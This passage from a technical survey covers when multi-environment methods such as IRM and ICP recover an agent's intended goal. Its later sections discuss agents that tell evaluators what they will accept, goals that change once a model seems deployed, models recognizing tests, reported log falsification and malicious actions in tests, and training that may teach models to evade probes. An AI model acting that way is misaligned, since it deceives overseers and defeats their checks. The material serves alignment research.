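All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint in the two training environments, so IRM selects the one with the lowest error, which uses both features. In the new environment, the best coefficient for *T* is −2√2, so if that environment is part of training, *T* violates the constraint, and no other combination of the two nuisance features can replace it. If the agent first encounters this environment at deployment, *T* is misleading and the predictor does much worse than guessing.

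The same thing can happen in larger models. A combination of *q* nuisance features has *q* adjustable weights, and each environment imposes only one equation on them, so a suitable combination exists as long as there are no more equations than weights and no environment is redundant. The variances need not be equal. If the nuisance variance in environment 2 were 2 instead of 1, the direction (1, 2)/√5 would have the same best coefficient in both environments.

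*T* also predicts better than the invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that whenever *m* is at most *q*, a predictor using only nuisance features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor, in every environment where the nuisance combination is linked to *Y* strongly enough.

A simulation to test the threshold used three invariant and six nuisance features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the nuisance features gave 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as badly as ERM on data where the nuisance features' link to *Y* was reversed. With more than six, it did far better and came close to the best invariant predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that is hard to find in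 training. Even above the threshold, IRM needed careful tuning and often collapsed to ERM's solution without it.

Methods that select from a list of variables can face a similar ambiguity. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives three simulated examples, each with two candidate features. In all three, two sets of features are invariant across the first two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third is added. The paper's method assigns probabilities to sets of features, so it can report both possibilities when there are only two environments. In one example, the remaining set contains both features, so a rule that chose the smallest invariant set after two environments would have wrongly left out a feature.

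### Nonlinear representations

No number of environments is enough by itself for neural networks, which can represent far more than weighted sums. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that is almost invariant across the training environments but behaves like ERM's solution outside them.

The construction places two balls in each training environment, one around the average nuisance values for *Y* = +1 and one around those for *Y* = −1. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean, so balls with a radius slightly larger than that distance contain almost all of an environment's data. The representation passes on only the invariant features for inputs inside the balls. For inputs outside, it passes on all features, and the classifier gives them the same weights as ERM.

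With 100 nuisance features of variance 1, at most four in a million training samples fall outside balls with a radius of about 14, so IRMv1's penalty is close to zero. On those samples, the predictor has ERM's lower error, so it can score better on the training objective than a truly invariant predictor.

With five training environments, the predictor matches ERM's solution on more than 99.9% of samples from a new environment whose average nuisance values are at least 44 away from the centre of every ball. If the nuisance features' link to *Y* is also strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The 97% figure also assumes that ERM's use of the nuisance features works reasonably well in every training environment.

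The theorem shows that IRM's objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would produce one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorize them. A network that learns smoother functions might never find it, but counting on this means relying on inductive bias, which was the original difficulty in CoinRun. The construction would fail if the training environments covered the full range of possibilities, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well as IRM.

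### A flaw in IRMv1 that more environments do not fix

IRMv1 can fail even when two environments contain enough information to find the right predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a simplified Colored MNIST that has only two inputs, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1. The shape input differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour input differs from the label in a share $\beta$ of cases, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other.

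Let *a* be the prediction when shape and colour both indicate +1, and *b* the prediction when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. In the two mirror-image cases, the predictions are −*a* and −*b*. With squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero when

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

For the equation to hold at two different values of $\beta$, the terms with $\beta$ and the terms without it must balance separately, so either *a* = *b* or *a* + *b* = 1.25. In the first case, the predictor ignores colour, and *a* and *b* are both 0 or both 0.8. In the second, they are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order, and the predictor depends on colour. Its penalty is still zero for every $\beta$, so adding environments of the same kind cannot rule it out.

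The next table compares the predictors that minimize each objective, with half the mean squared error as the loss. "IRMv1" here means the limit of a very large penalty.

| Method | Colour wrong in 20% | Colour wrong in 25% | Colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with its full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the environment where colour is misleading, because its penalty is weaker than IRM's constraint. When shape and colour both indicate +1, IRMv1's solution predicts 0.956, but *Y* averages 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When only shape indicates +1, the solution predicts 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel in the slope that IRMv1 measures. The predictor violates IRM's full constraint,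 which applies to each case separately.

Adding training environments does not help if colour is wrong in fewer than about 28% of cases in each one. IRMv1 chooses the shape-only predictor if colour is wrong in between 29% and 71% of cases on average across environments. The flaw also disappears when shape is wrong in more than about 15% but fewer than 85% of cases. It did not appear in the original Colored MNIST because shape is wrong in 25% of cases there. Success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on a task where the intended feature is more predictive than it was in the benchmark.

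The problem was milder in real networks. On images with these error rates, networks trained with IRMv1 did about as badly as those trained with ERM, not worse. The failure was clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the simplified problem.

### More than one invariant predictor

Several invariant predictors can satisfy even IRM's full constraint, and the one with the lowest training error may be the wrong one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives another example, with two features that can each be −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average of *Y* given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature. Either feature alone therefore gives an invariant predictor, but a predictor that uses both is not invariant.

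The first feature is non-zero in two-thirds of cases in every environment, while the second ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the environment. If the second feature is non-zero in more than two-thirds of cases in each training environment, it gives the lower error, and IRM selects it. In a new environment where the second feature is almost always zero, the predictor is hardly better than one that ignores its input, though the first feature would have been as useful as before.

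In this example, almost any two environments are enough to find all the invariant predictors, so the problem is not a lack of environments. The designer could avoid it by requiring the features, and not just their relation to *Y*, to have the same distribution in every environment. But this would rule out every useful predictor whenever success is more common in some environments than in others, as it usually is when levels differ in difficulty. ICP would return the empty set here, leaving the designer without a predictor.

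### Finite data

The results so far assume unlimited data from each environment. With finite samples, random variation makes even an invariant feature look slightly different across environments. If IRM required exact equality, it would very likely reject every useful predictor.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* illustrates this with three environments. Shape is wrong in 25% of cases in all three, while colour is wrong in 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the environment. To imitate sampling error, the researchers changed these rates by at most half a percentage point. The linear version of IRM found the invariant predictor with the exact rates, but with the changed rates only a predictor that always outputs zero satisfied its constraint. IRMv1 gave nearly the same results for both sets of rates while $\lambda$ was small, but at larger values it suddenly switched to the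 zero predictor on the changed rates. This may help explain the collapsed runs that Dranker and colleagues saw when they had little data.

The natural remedy is to allow small violations and tighten the tolerance as the data grow. The tolerance has to be larger than the sampling error but smaller than the real differences that nuisance features show between environments. If those differences are small, there may be no such tolerance. Methods that test sets of variables have the same difficulty. Patel finds that recovering the parents from finite samples requires a margin between the invariant sets and all the others. The number of candidate variables adds only a logarithmic term to the amount of data needed, most of which goes to estimating how *Y* depends on each set.

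### Stronger assumptions, fewer environments

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a solution to IRM's two-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case error, without assuming linear relations or Gaussian noise. Their set of environments includes every distribution that preserves the relation between *Y* and certain features, so a competing invariant feature like the one above cannot exist.

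However, Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem assumes that whatever is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others. This assumption can fail when there are too few environments, and they acknowledge that nobody has found conditions that guarantee it in their general setting. The training environments must also together cover every value of the invariant features. The theorem is therefore best read as a defence of IRM's objective once the environments are known to be adequate.

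Whether a few environments are enough depends partly on how the possible environments are related. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* considers families of environments that vary with a parameter, such as the share of images with the wrong colour. If the probabilities are only required to change continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments from one part of the range may give no information about the rest. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter (functions such as polynomials, whose behaviour over a short stretch determines them everywhere), almost any two environments are enough for IRM's full constraint, provided that the inputs and *Y* have finitely many values. For the linear version of IRM, the proof requires infinitely many environments.

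This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. With finitely many possible inputs, there are only finitely many ways to group them into features, and an unstable grouping would look stable in two environments only by coincidence. With continuous features, a learner can adjust the weights to produce such a coincidence, as with *T*.

Other methods use information that IRM discards. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rosenfeld and colleagues' model and uses the distribution of the inputs for a given value of *Y*. One of its methods, ISR-Cov, computes the covariance matrix of the inputs for which *Y* = +1 in each of two environments and subtracts one matrix from the other. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices, so their contribution cancels and the difference comes only from the nuisance features. The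 method removes the directions in which this difference appears, then trains an ordinary classifier.

ISR-Cov needs only two environments if their nuisance variances differ. In the two-feature example with variances of 1 and 2, it would remove both nuisance features, even though a combination of them still satisfies IRM's constraint. With equal variances, the subtraction would leave nothing and the method would fail.

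In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allow the nuisance features to have complicated, partly random covariances. Their method divides the environments into groups. Each round, it takes a new group and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, for a given value of *Y*, match across that group. A nuisance combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes a large share of those that remain. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of *q*. Chen and colleagues also prove that under the same assumptions, ERM and IRM can still fail when *m* is at most *q*.

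| Method | Environments needed for *q* nuisance features | Main additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | More than *q* | The training procedure finds the best solution |
| ISR-Mean, which compares averages | *q* + 1 | The number of nuisance features is known |
| ISR-Multiclass, for *k* classes | *q*/*k*, rounded up, plus 1 | The classes provide different information |
| Iterative feature matching | Proportional to log *q* | The number of invariant features is known |
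| ISR-Cov | 2 | The nuisance variances differ |

All of these guarantees are for linear mixtures. The alternatives to IRM also assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given *Y* in every environment, which IRM does not require. If the coin is easier to see in some levels of a game than in others, the agent's evidence of the coin will vary between environments, and these methods could discard that evidence as a nuisance.

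*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, can determine the causal graph for any model that has no loops and is "bijective", meaning that the noise and the variables determine each other exactly. The environments must also differ in a way that leaves the causal mechanisms intact. The graph would identify the parents of *Y* directly, but someone would first have to supply the variables.

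### Number and diversity

Zhou, Li and colleagues argued in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (June 2026) that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of any nuisance feature, given the invariant features. In their main model, if the nuisance features relate to *Y* in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

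When the environments do differ, the amount of data needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2},$$

where *d* is the total number of features and *k* the number of invariant ones. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data requirement, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. This formula assumes that the environments already differ in every nuisance direction. Their general condition for that requires at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, which is again one more than the number of nuisance features.

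A large $\gamma$ does not ensure that every direction varies. In the two-feature example, the nuisance averages (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by 1 in each feature, but both sum to 1, and *T* is built from the sum. Moving the averages further apart, to (3, 0) and (0, 3), would triple $\gamma$ and leave *T* just as stable. A third environment helps only if its nuisance averages have a different sum.

Zhou and colleagues' simulations support the emphasis on diversity. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features their method correctly identified from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%. But diversity also helped ordinary training (ERM). On Colored MNIST, going from no diversity to high diversity improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 23 percentage points for IRM and 22 for ERM, so more varied environments may help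 whether or not the designer uses an invariance method.

Zhou and colleagues also show that in some problems with as few as two environments, an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. The proof assumes that a certain kind of search problem is hard, which they motivate but do not derive from established results. Gu and colleagues' hardness result has stronger support, but it concerns the worst case, while Zhou and colleagues' result concerns typical instances of a constructed family.

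### Counting the features a goal could be confused with

To apply these thresholds to an agent, we need to know *q*, the number of incidental features that could be confused with the intended goal. Nobody can list these features for an agent that learns from pixels or text. In CoinRun, the wall is easy to name in hindsight, but the coin's position also correlated with the end of the level, the distance travelled and the time elapsed, and a network may represent combinations of these that have no name. If its representation had 256 dimensions and only six of them concerned the coin, the linear theory would require more than 250 environments in the worst case, but the original CoinRun levels provide only one.

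Training results do not show whether there are enough environments. With too few, IRM can find a predictor that satisfies its constraint in every training environment and has a lower error than the right one. Low error and apparent invariance are therefore weak evidence that a designer has excluded every proxy. Several of the methods that need fewer environments do not solve this problem either, because the designer has to specify how many features are invariant or how many are not.

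The effective number may be smaller than the size of the representation suggests, since the learner has no reason to use a feature that is unrelated to success in all the training environments. The thresholds also apply to environments that differ haphazardly. Suppose that one environment in the two-feature example had nuisance averages of (0, 0), so that neither feature predicted *Y* there. The best coefficient for *T* would be zero in that environment and √2 in the others, and the same comparison would rule out any other nuisance combination that predicts *Y* elsewhere. Placing the coin at random has a similar effect in CoinRun, because it weakens the coin's link to the wall, the distance travelled and every other feature of position at once, without anyone having to list them. It would not help with a proxy unrelated to position, such as the coin's colour.

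An observer who compares a short, fixed list of possible goals may need fewer environments than one who learns features from raw data. Two listed goals will rarely predict the same behaviour in several varied environments by accident, so a few environments may be enough to separate them. But this only identifies the best goal on the list. If the agent pursues a combination that isn't on the list, more environments can show that every listed goal is wrong, but not what the right one is.

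## Proxies that are as stable as the goal

Adding training environments helps rule out a proxy whose link to the reward changes in some of them, as the wall's does once the coin moves. But some proxies are as closely tied to the reward as the intended goal is in every environment a designer can train on, so adding environments does not separate the two. Other proxies have a more stable link to the reward than the goal does, and varied environments can then lead an invariance method to select the proxy.

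### When training leaves two goals open

Friedl and colleagues call this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let $U$ be the training reward, $\tilde U$ some other goal and $\mathcal S$ the set of training environments. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training environment:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} E^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi} E^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

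Here $\pi$ ranges over policies, and $E^{\pi}_{\sigma}$ is the average result of following $\pi$ in environment $\sigma$. The other goal $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from the reward $U$ if, in at least one possible environment, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ scores very badly on $U$.

Friedl and colleagues use these two definitions to prove that an agent with a correct model of the world can still misgeneralize its goal. Their impossibility lemma concerns training that is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$. It states that if such training may produce any agent that acts optimally for $U$ in all the training environments, then it may produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ elsewhere.

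The proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that whatever is best for $\tilde U$ in training is also best for $U$. The lemma therefore also applies to any training set that contains only levels that are non-distinguishing in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sense.

The lemma depends on a premise of *indifference*. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A strategy that trains an agent until it reaches a set level of performance is not indifferent between a capable agent and an incapable one, but it may well be indifferent between two agents that reach that level with different goals.

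### An evaluator between the goal and the reward

In CoinRun, a program computes the reward from the state of the game. In many other cases, a person or another AI system judges the agent's work, and the reward depends on that judgement. One of Friedl and colleagues' examples is an AI system that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect, using labels from a human engineer.

Suppose the engineer checks each of the system's answers. Let *G* be 1 if the answer is true, which is the intended goal, and 0 if not. Let *J* be 1 if the engineer judges the answer to be true and 0 if not. The reward *Y* equals *J*. The system's answers are true 60% of the time in both environments. The engineer misjudges a random 5% of answers in environment 1, where the programs are short, and a random 20% in environment 2, where they are long. With unlimited data, the probability of reward is as follows.

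| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | Rejected |
| *G* | 0.95 if *G* is true, 0.05 if false | 0.80 if *G* is true, 0.20 if false | Rejected |
| *J* | 1 if *J* is true, 0 if false | The same | Kept |
| *G* and *J* | 1 if *J* is true, 0 if false, whatever *G* is | The same | Kept |

ICP returns *J*, the engineer's judgement, because it is the parent of the reward and the truth of the answer is only an indirect cause. This is an inference from Peters and colleagues' results about parents, applied to an invented case, and not an experimental finding.

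ICP chose the wrong feature because the environments varied. If the engineer misjudged 5% of answers in both environments, *G* would predict the reward equally well in each, so {*G*} and {*J*} would both pass and ICP would return nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set of variables that ICP identifies but never shrink it. In this example, ICP could only ever identify *J*.

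A designer could get a better answer by leaving *J* off the list of candidates. If the engineer's error rate is constant and the share of true answers varies, ICP returns *G*, because the engineer's errors count as noise in the reward. But if the error rate varies, leaving out *J* turns that variation into an intervention on *Y*, and ICP rejects every subset. The designer also can't leave out *J* when a network learns its own features, since the network can use anything in its input that helps to predict the judgement.

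### Random and predictable errors

A reward that depends on the engineer's judgement does not necessarily make the system dishonest. If the engineer misjudges 20% of answers at random, a true answer is rewarded 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, so the system does best by answering truthfully. Now suppose the engineer is always wrong about the 20% of programs that have subtle bugs but neat documentation, and always right about the rest. The error rate is the same, but a system that can recognize those programs gets the most reward by calling them correct.

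Friedl and colleagues define *learnable mistakes* to capture this difference. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training environment, the answer most likely to be true given the agent's observations differs from the answer most likely to match the evaluator's verdict. For a yes-or-no question whose answer the agent knows, this means the evaluator is wrong more than half the time in some class of cases the agent can recognize.

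If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that acts optimally for the reward is provably an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept instead of the one it believes. The proof does not need the premise of indifference, because the simulator earns more reward than an honest agent. It covers single decisions that affect nothing except the reward, so it does not directly apply to agents that act over many steps.

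A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another environment. The honest agent and the simulator then earn the same reward in training, so an indifferent training strategy may produce either. The next table compares these results with what ICP would return in the example, given both *G* and *J* as candidates.

| Engineer's errors in training | ICP's output | Answer that earns the most reward |
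|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The true one |
| Random, at the same rate everywhere | Nothing | The true one |
| Random, at rates that vary but stay below 50% | *J* | The true one |
| Predictable, and more common in some environments | *J* | The one the engineer will accept |

In the first three cases, the true answer is also the best guess at the engineer's verdict, so an honest agent and a simulator behave identically in training. In the third case, ICP correctly chooses *J* to explain the reward, but this does not show that training would produce a simulator. It would be a mistake to treat ICP's output as the goal the agent should have, because that would make the engineer's approval the goal.

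IRM has a different problem in the third case. The engineer's judgement comes after the system's answer, so it is not part of the input, and nothing in the input predicts random errors. The best available feature is whether the answer is true, but IRM's constraint excludes it because its relationship to the reward differs between the two environments. ERM, trained on equal amounts of data from both environments, would predict a reward of 0.875 for true answers and 0.125 for false ones. Those figures are slightly wrong in each environment, but they rank true answers above false ones.

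### Features that never change in training

Let $\tau$ be 1 while the agent is in training and 0 otherwise, and consider the goal

$$\tilde U=\begin{cases}U & \text{if }\tau=1,\\ V & \text{if }\tau=0,\end{cases}$$

where $V$ is any other goal. In every training environment $\tau$ is 1, so $\tilde U$ and $U$ are identical and training is ambiguous between them, however many environments the designer adds. An environment with $\tau=0$ would distinguish the two goals, but $\tau$ becomes 1 as soon as the designer trains the agent there. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designer could have moved the coin at any time.

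ICP would not return $\tau$ as a parent of the reward, because any set of variables that passes with $\tau$ also passes without it. But this is not evidence about the agent's goal, because ICP compares environments only at values that occur in the data, and the data contain no cases with $\tau=0$.

However, an agent can only act on what it can detect. The designer cannot make $\tau$ equal to 0 in training but can make training look like deployment. An agent that pursues $V$ whenever it seems to be deployed would then sometimes do so in training, and training would penalize it. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have to rely on signs of deployment that training fails to imitate convincingly, such as news of events after training ended.

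"Someone will check this" is harder to vary than "this is training", because feedback can come only from cases that something has checked, even when the agent is trained on records of real use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. They also warn that if developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve models on those tests, they may keep selecting for models that misbehave only when unmonitored. Secret spot checks on work that appears unmonitored would help, if the agent could not tell which work they covered.

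### Models that recognize tests

An agent must be able to recognize tests to have a goal that depends on whether it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the most capable language models can often recognize tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for strategic deception and sabotage by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The introduction to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment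 at all for a similar reason.

Other developers report similar findings. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of it unverbalized. Anthropic also reports significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how such reasoning developed in OpenAI's o3 model during a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of these tests were part of its training. "Metagaming", their broader term for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, also became more common.

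Later training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released the model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

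A model that recognizes a test may still have the same goal outside tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from acting on that recognition in its literature review. It cites one study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a "compliance gap" of more than 1%, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in earlier experiments, reasoning about being tested causally affected how often o3 misbehaved.

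Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking simulated outside projects, in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often considered that the setting might be simulated, but the institute could not yet say how much this influenced its actions.

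Building tests from real use can make them less recognizable. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using another model to simulate the responses of software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed such awareness. The improvement therefore isn't explained by stated awareness, although unstated awareness could still explain it. The simulation was also imperfect, since a judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

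### What would separate the goals

When a program computes the reward from the facts, the evaluator's judgement is no longer a separate feature. Examples are the coin reward and a reward for a mathematical proof that passes a proof checker. Friedl and colleagues note that an evaluator that always outputs the truth cannot make learnable mistakes. However, this excludes the simulator completely only if the computation is right in every possible environment, including any in which a sensor breaks or someone tampers with the program. One failure outside training is enough for the second theorem to apply. Designers also cannot use such a reward for facts they cannot observe. Even a correct reward does not determine which goal the agent learns. CoinRun's reward was correct, and an agent whose goal depends on $\tau$ earns full reward in training.

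Better-informed evaluators would make fewer mistakes. Friedl and colleagues compare this to the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. But more information helps only if the evaluator can interpret it. In another of their examples, a human receives laser distance measurements streamed from a drone but cannot make sense of them.

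An agent has an incentive to simulate the evaluator unless the evaluator is right more often than not in every class of cases that the agent can recognize and knows the answer to. A low average error rate does not show this, since an evaluator with a 1% error rate may always be wrong about the same recognizable 1% of cases. Even if an evaluator met this standard in training, the honest agent and the simulator would still be indistinguishable there.

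Evidence from inside the model could distinguish agents that behave identically. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result for honest answers doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. Given a random prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time.

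Such a probe detects what a model recognizes rather than what it pursues. A designer would need to measure the goal itself, and to check that measure on models whose goals researchers already know. The measure would also have to stay accurate if the designer used it in training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against probes or written reasoning may teach a model to avoid detection. Written reasoning is already becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

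Researchers could also try to suppress a model's internal recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. This would vary the model's representation of $\tau$ while $\tau$ itself stays at 1. If the suppression worked and the behaviour did not change, that would be evidence against a goal that depends on being tested.

The remaining possibility is that training favours the intended goal. A preference for simpler solutions might favour honesty, because a simulator has to represent the evaluator as well as the facts. But in CoinRun, a similar preference probably favoured "go right". A goal that depends on $\tau$ is more complicated than one that does not, but the added complexity may be small for a model that already distinguishes tests from deployment. The growth of metagaming in o3 suggests that reinforcement learning may favour attention to the reward mechanism,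 which designers do not want.

A designer who relies on such a preference would have to show that it exists for the particular network and training procedure. Performance in the training environments cannot show this, because the competing agents behave identically there. The designer could look for the preference in smaller models by training them on ambiguous tasks and then testing them where the competing goals lead to different behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. The designer would also need a reason to expect the same preference in the larger model.

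## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour in several environments

An agent's behaviour often varies between environments even when its goal does not. A mouse that turns left to reach some cheese will turn right if someone blocks the left-hand passage. The best action depends on the *dynamics* of the environment, meaning the rules that determine which state follows each action. If *Y* is the agent's action, the relation between *Y* and what the agent sees can therefore change from one environment to another, and ICP may reject every subset of features. The reward that makes the actions worth taking may still be the same in every environment.

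In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their past decisions predicts the effects of a new policy poorly. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) apply the same argument to inferring a reward from behaviour. Many rewards may reproduce what an agent does now, but an observer needs the agent's actual reward to predict the agent's behaviour in a changed environment.

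### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues study an agent with a finite list of states and actions. They assume *entropy-regularized* choice, in which the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It then takes every action some of the time, and better actions more often. Its probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)\Big]\Big).$$

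Here *r* is the reward, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\eta$ sets how random the agent is. The value $v(s)$ is the discounted total, including the bonus, that the agent expects to collect from state *s* onwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\eta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

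With enough observations, an observer can estimate $\pi$ and *T*, but not *v*. Cao and colleagues prove that putting any function *v* into this formula gives a reward for which the observed behaviour is optimal. One environment therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. The reason is that an action may be attractive in itself or because of where it leads, and behaviour in one environment shows only the combined effect of the two.

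An invented example shows how much this leaves open. A robot moves between rooms A and B. In either room, pressing a red button sends it to room A and pressing a green button sends it to room B. Suppose $\eta=1$, $\gamma=0.5$, and the robot presses green 73% of the time in both rooms. Let $x=v(B)-v(A)$. Apart from a constant that never affects behaviour, the formula gives a reward of $x$ for each step that starts in room B, plus $1-x/2$ for each press of the green button.

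Every value of *x* fits the data equally well. If *x* is 2, the robot likes room B and doesn't care about the buttons. If *x* is 0, it likes pressing green and doesn't care about the rooms. If *x* is −2, it dislikes room B but likes pressing green enough to keep going there. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the robot likes the room where it spends most of its time.

### What a second environment adds

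Now suppose an engineer swaps the wiring, so that green leads to room A and red to room B, and the robot knows this. Or suppose the observer watches a more patient robot with the same reward, the original wiring and a discount rate of 0.9. The table shows how often each kind of robot would press green.

| Reward | Original | Wiring swapped | Discount rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step in room B (*x* = 2) | 73% | 27% | 86% |
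| 1 per press of green (*x* = 0) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| −2 per step in room B, 2 per press of green (*x* = −2) | 73% | 95% | 55% |

Either change is enough to determine *x*. If the robot presses green 27% of the time after the swap, *x* must be 2, and the robot's goal is room B. ICP would return the empty set here because, with pressing green as *Y* and the room as the only candidate variable, the relation changes from 73% to 27% whichever subset it tests.

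Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two environments with discount rates $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and dynamics *T* and $\tilde T$. They call the pair *value-distinguishing* if, whenever two functions *w* and $\tilde w$ satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of the functions is constant. Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that would leave behaviour the same in one of the environments. The condition therefore requires that only one kind of change escapes notice in both, which is adding the same amount to every reward. When it holds, behaviour in the two environments determines the reward up to a constant.

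Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the tables of transition probabilities under action *a* in the two environments, $I$ for the identity matrix, $k$ for the number of actions and $|\mathcal S|$ for the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

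$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1.$$

The matrix has $2|\mathcal S|$ columns, one for each unknown value of a state, and the required rank is one less because of the harmless constant. For the robot, the required rank is 3, and both changes in the table give that rank. The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them met it.

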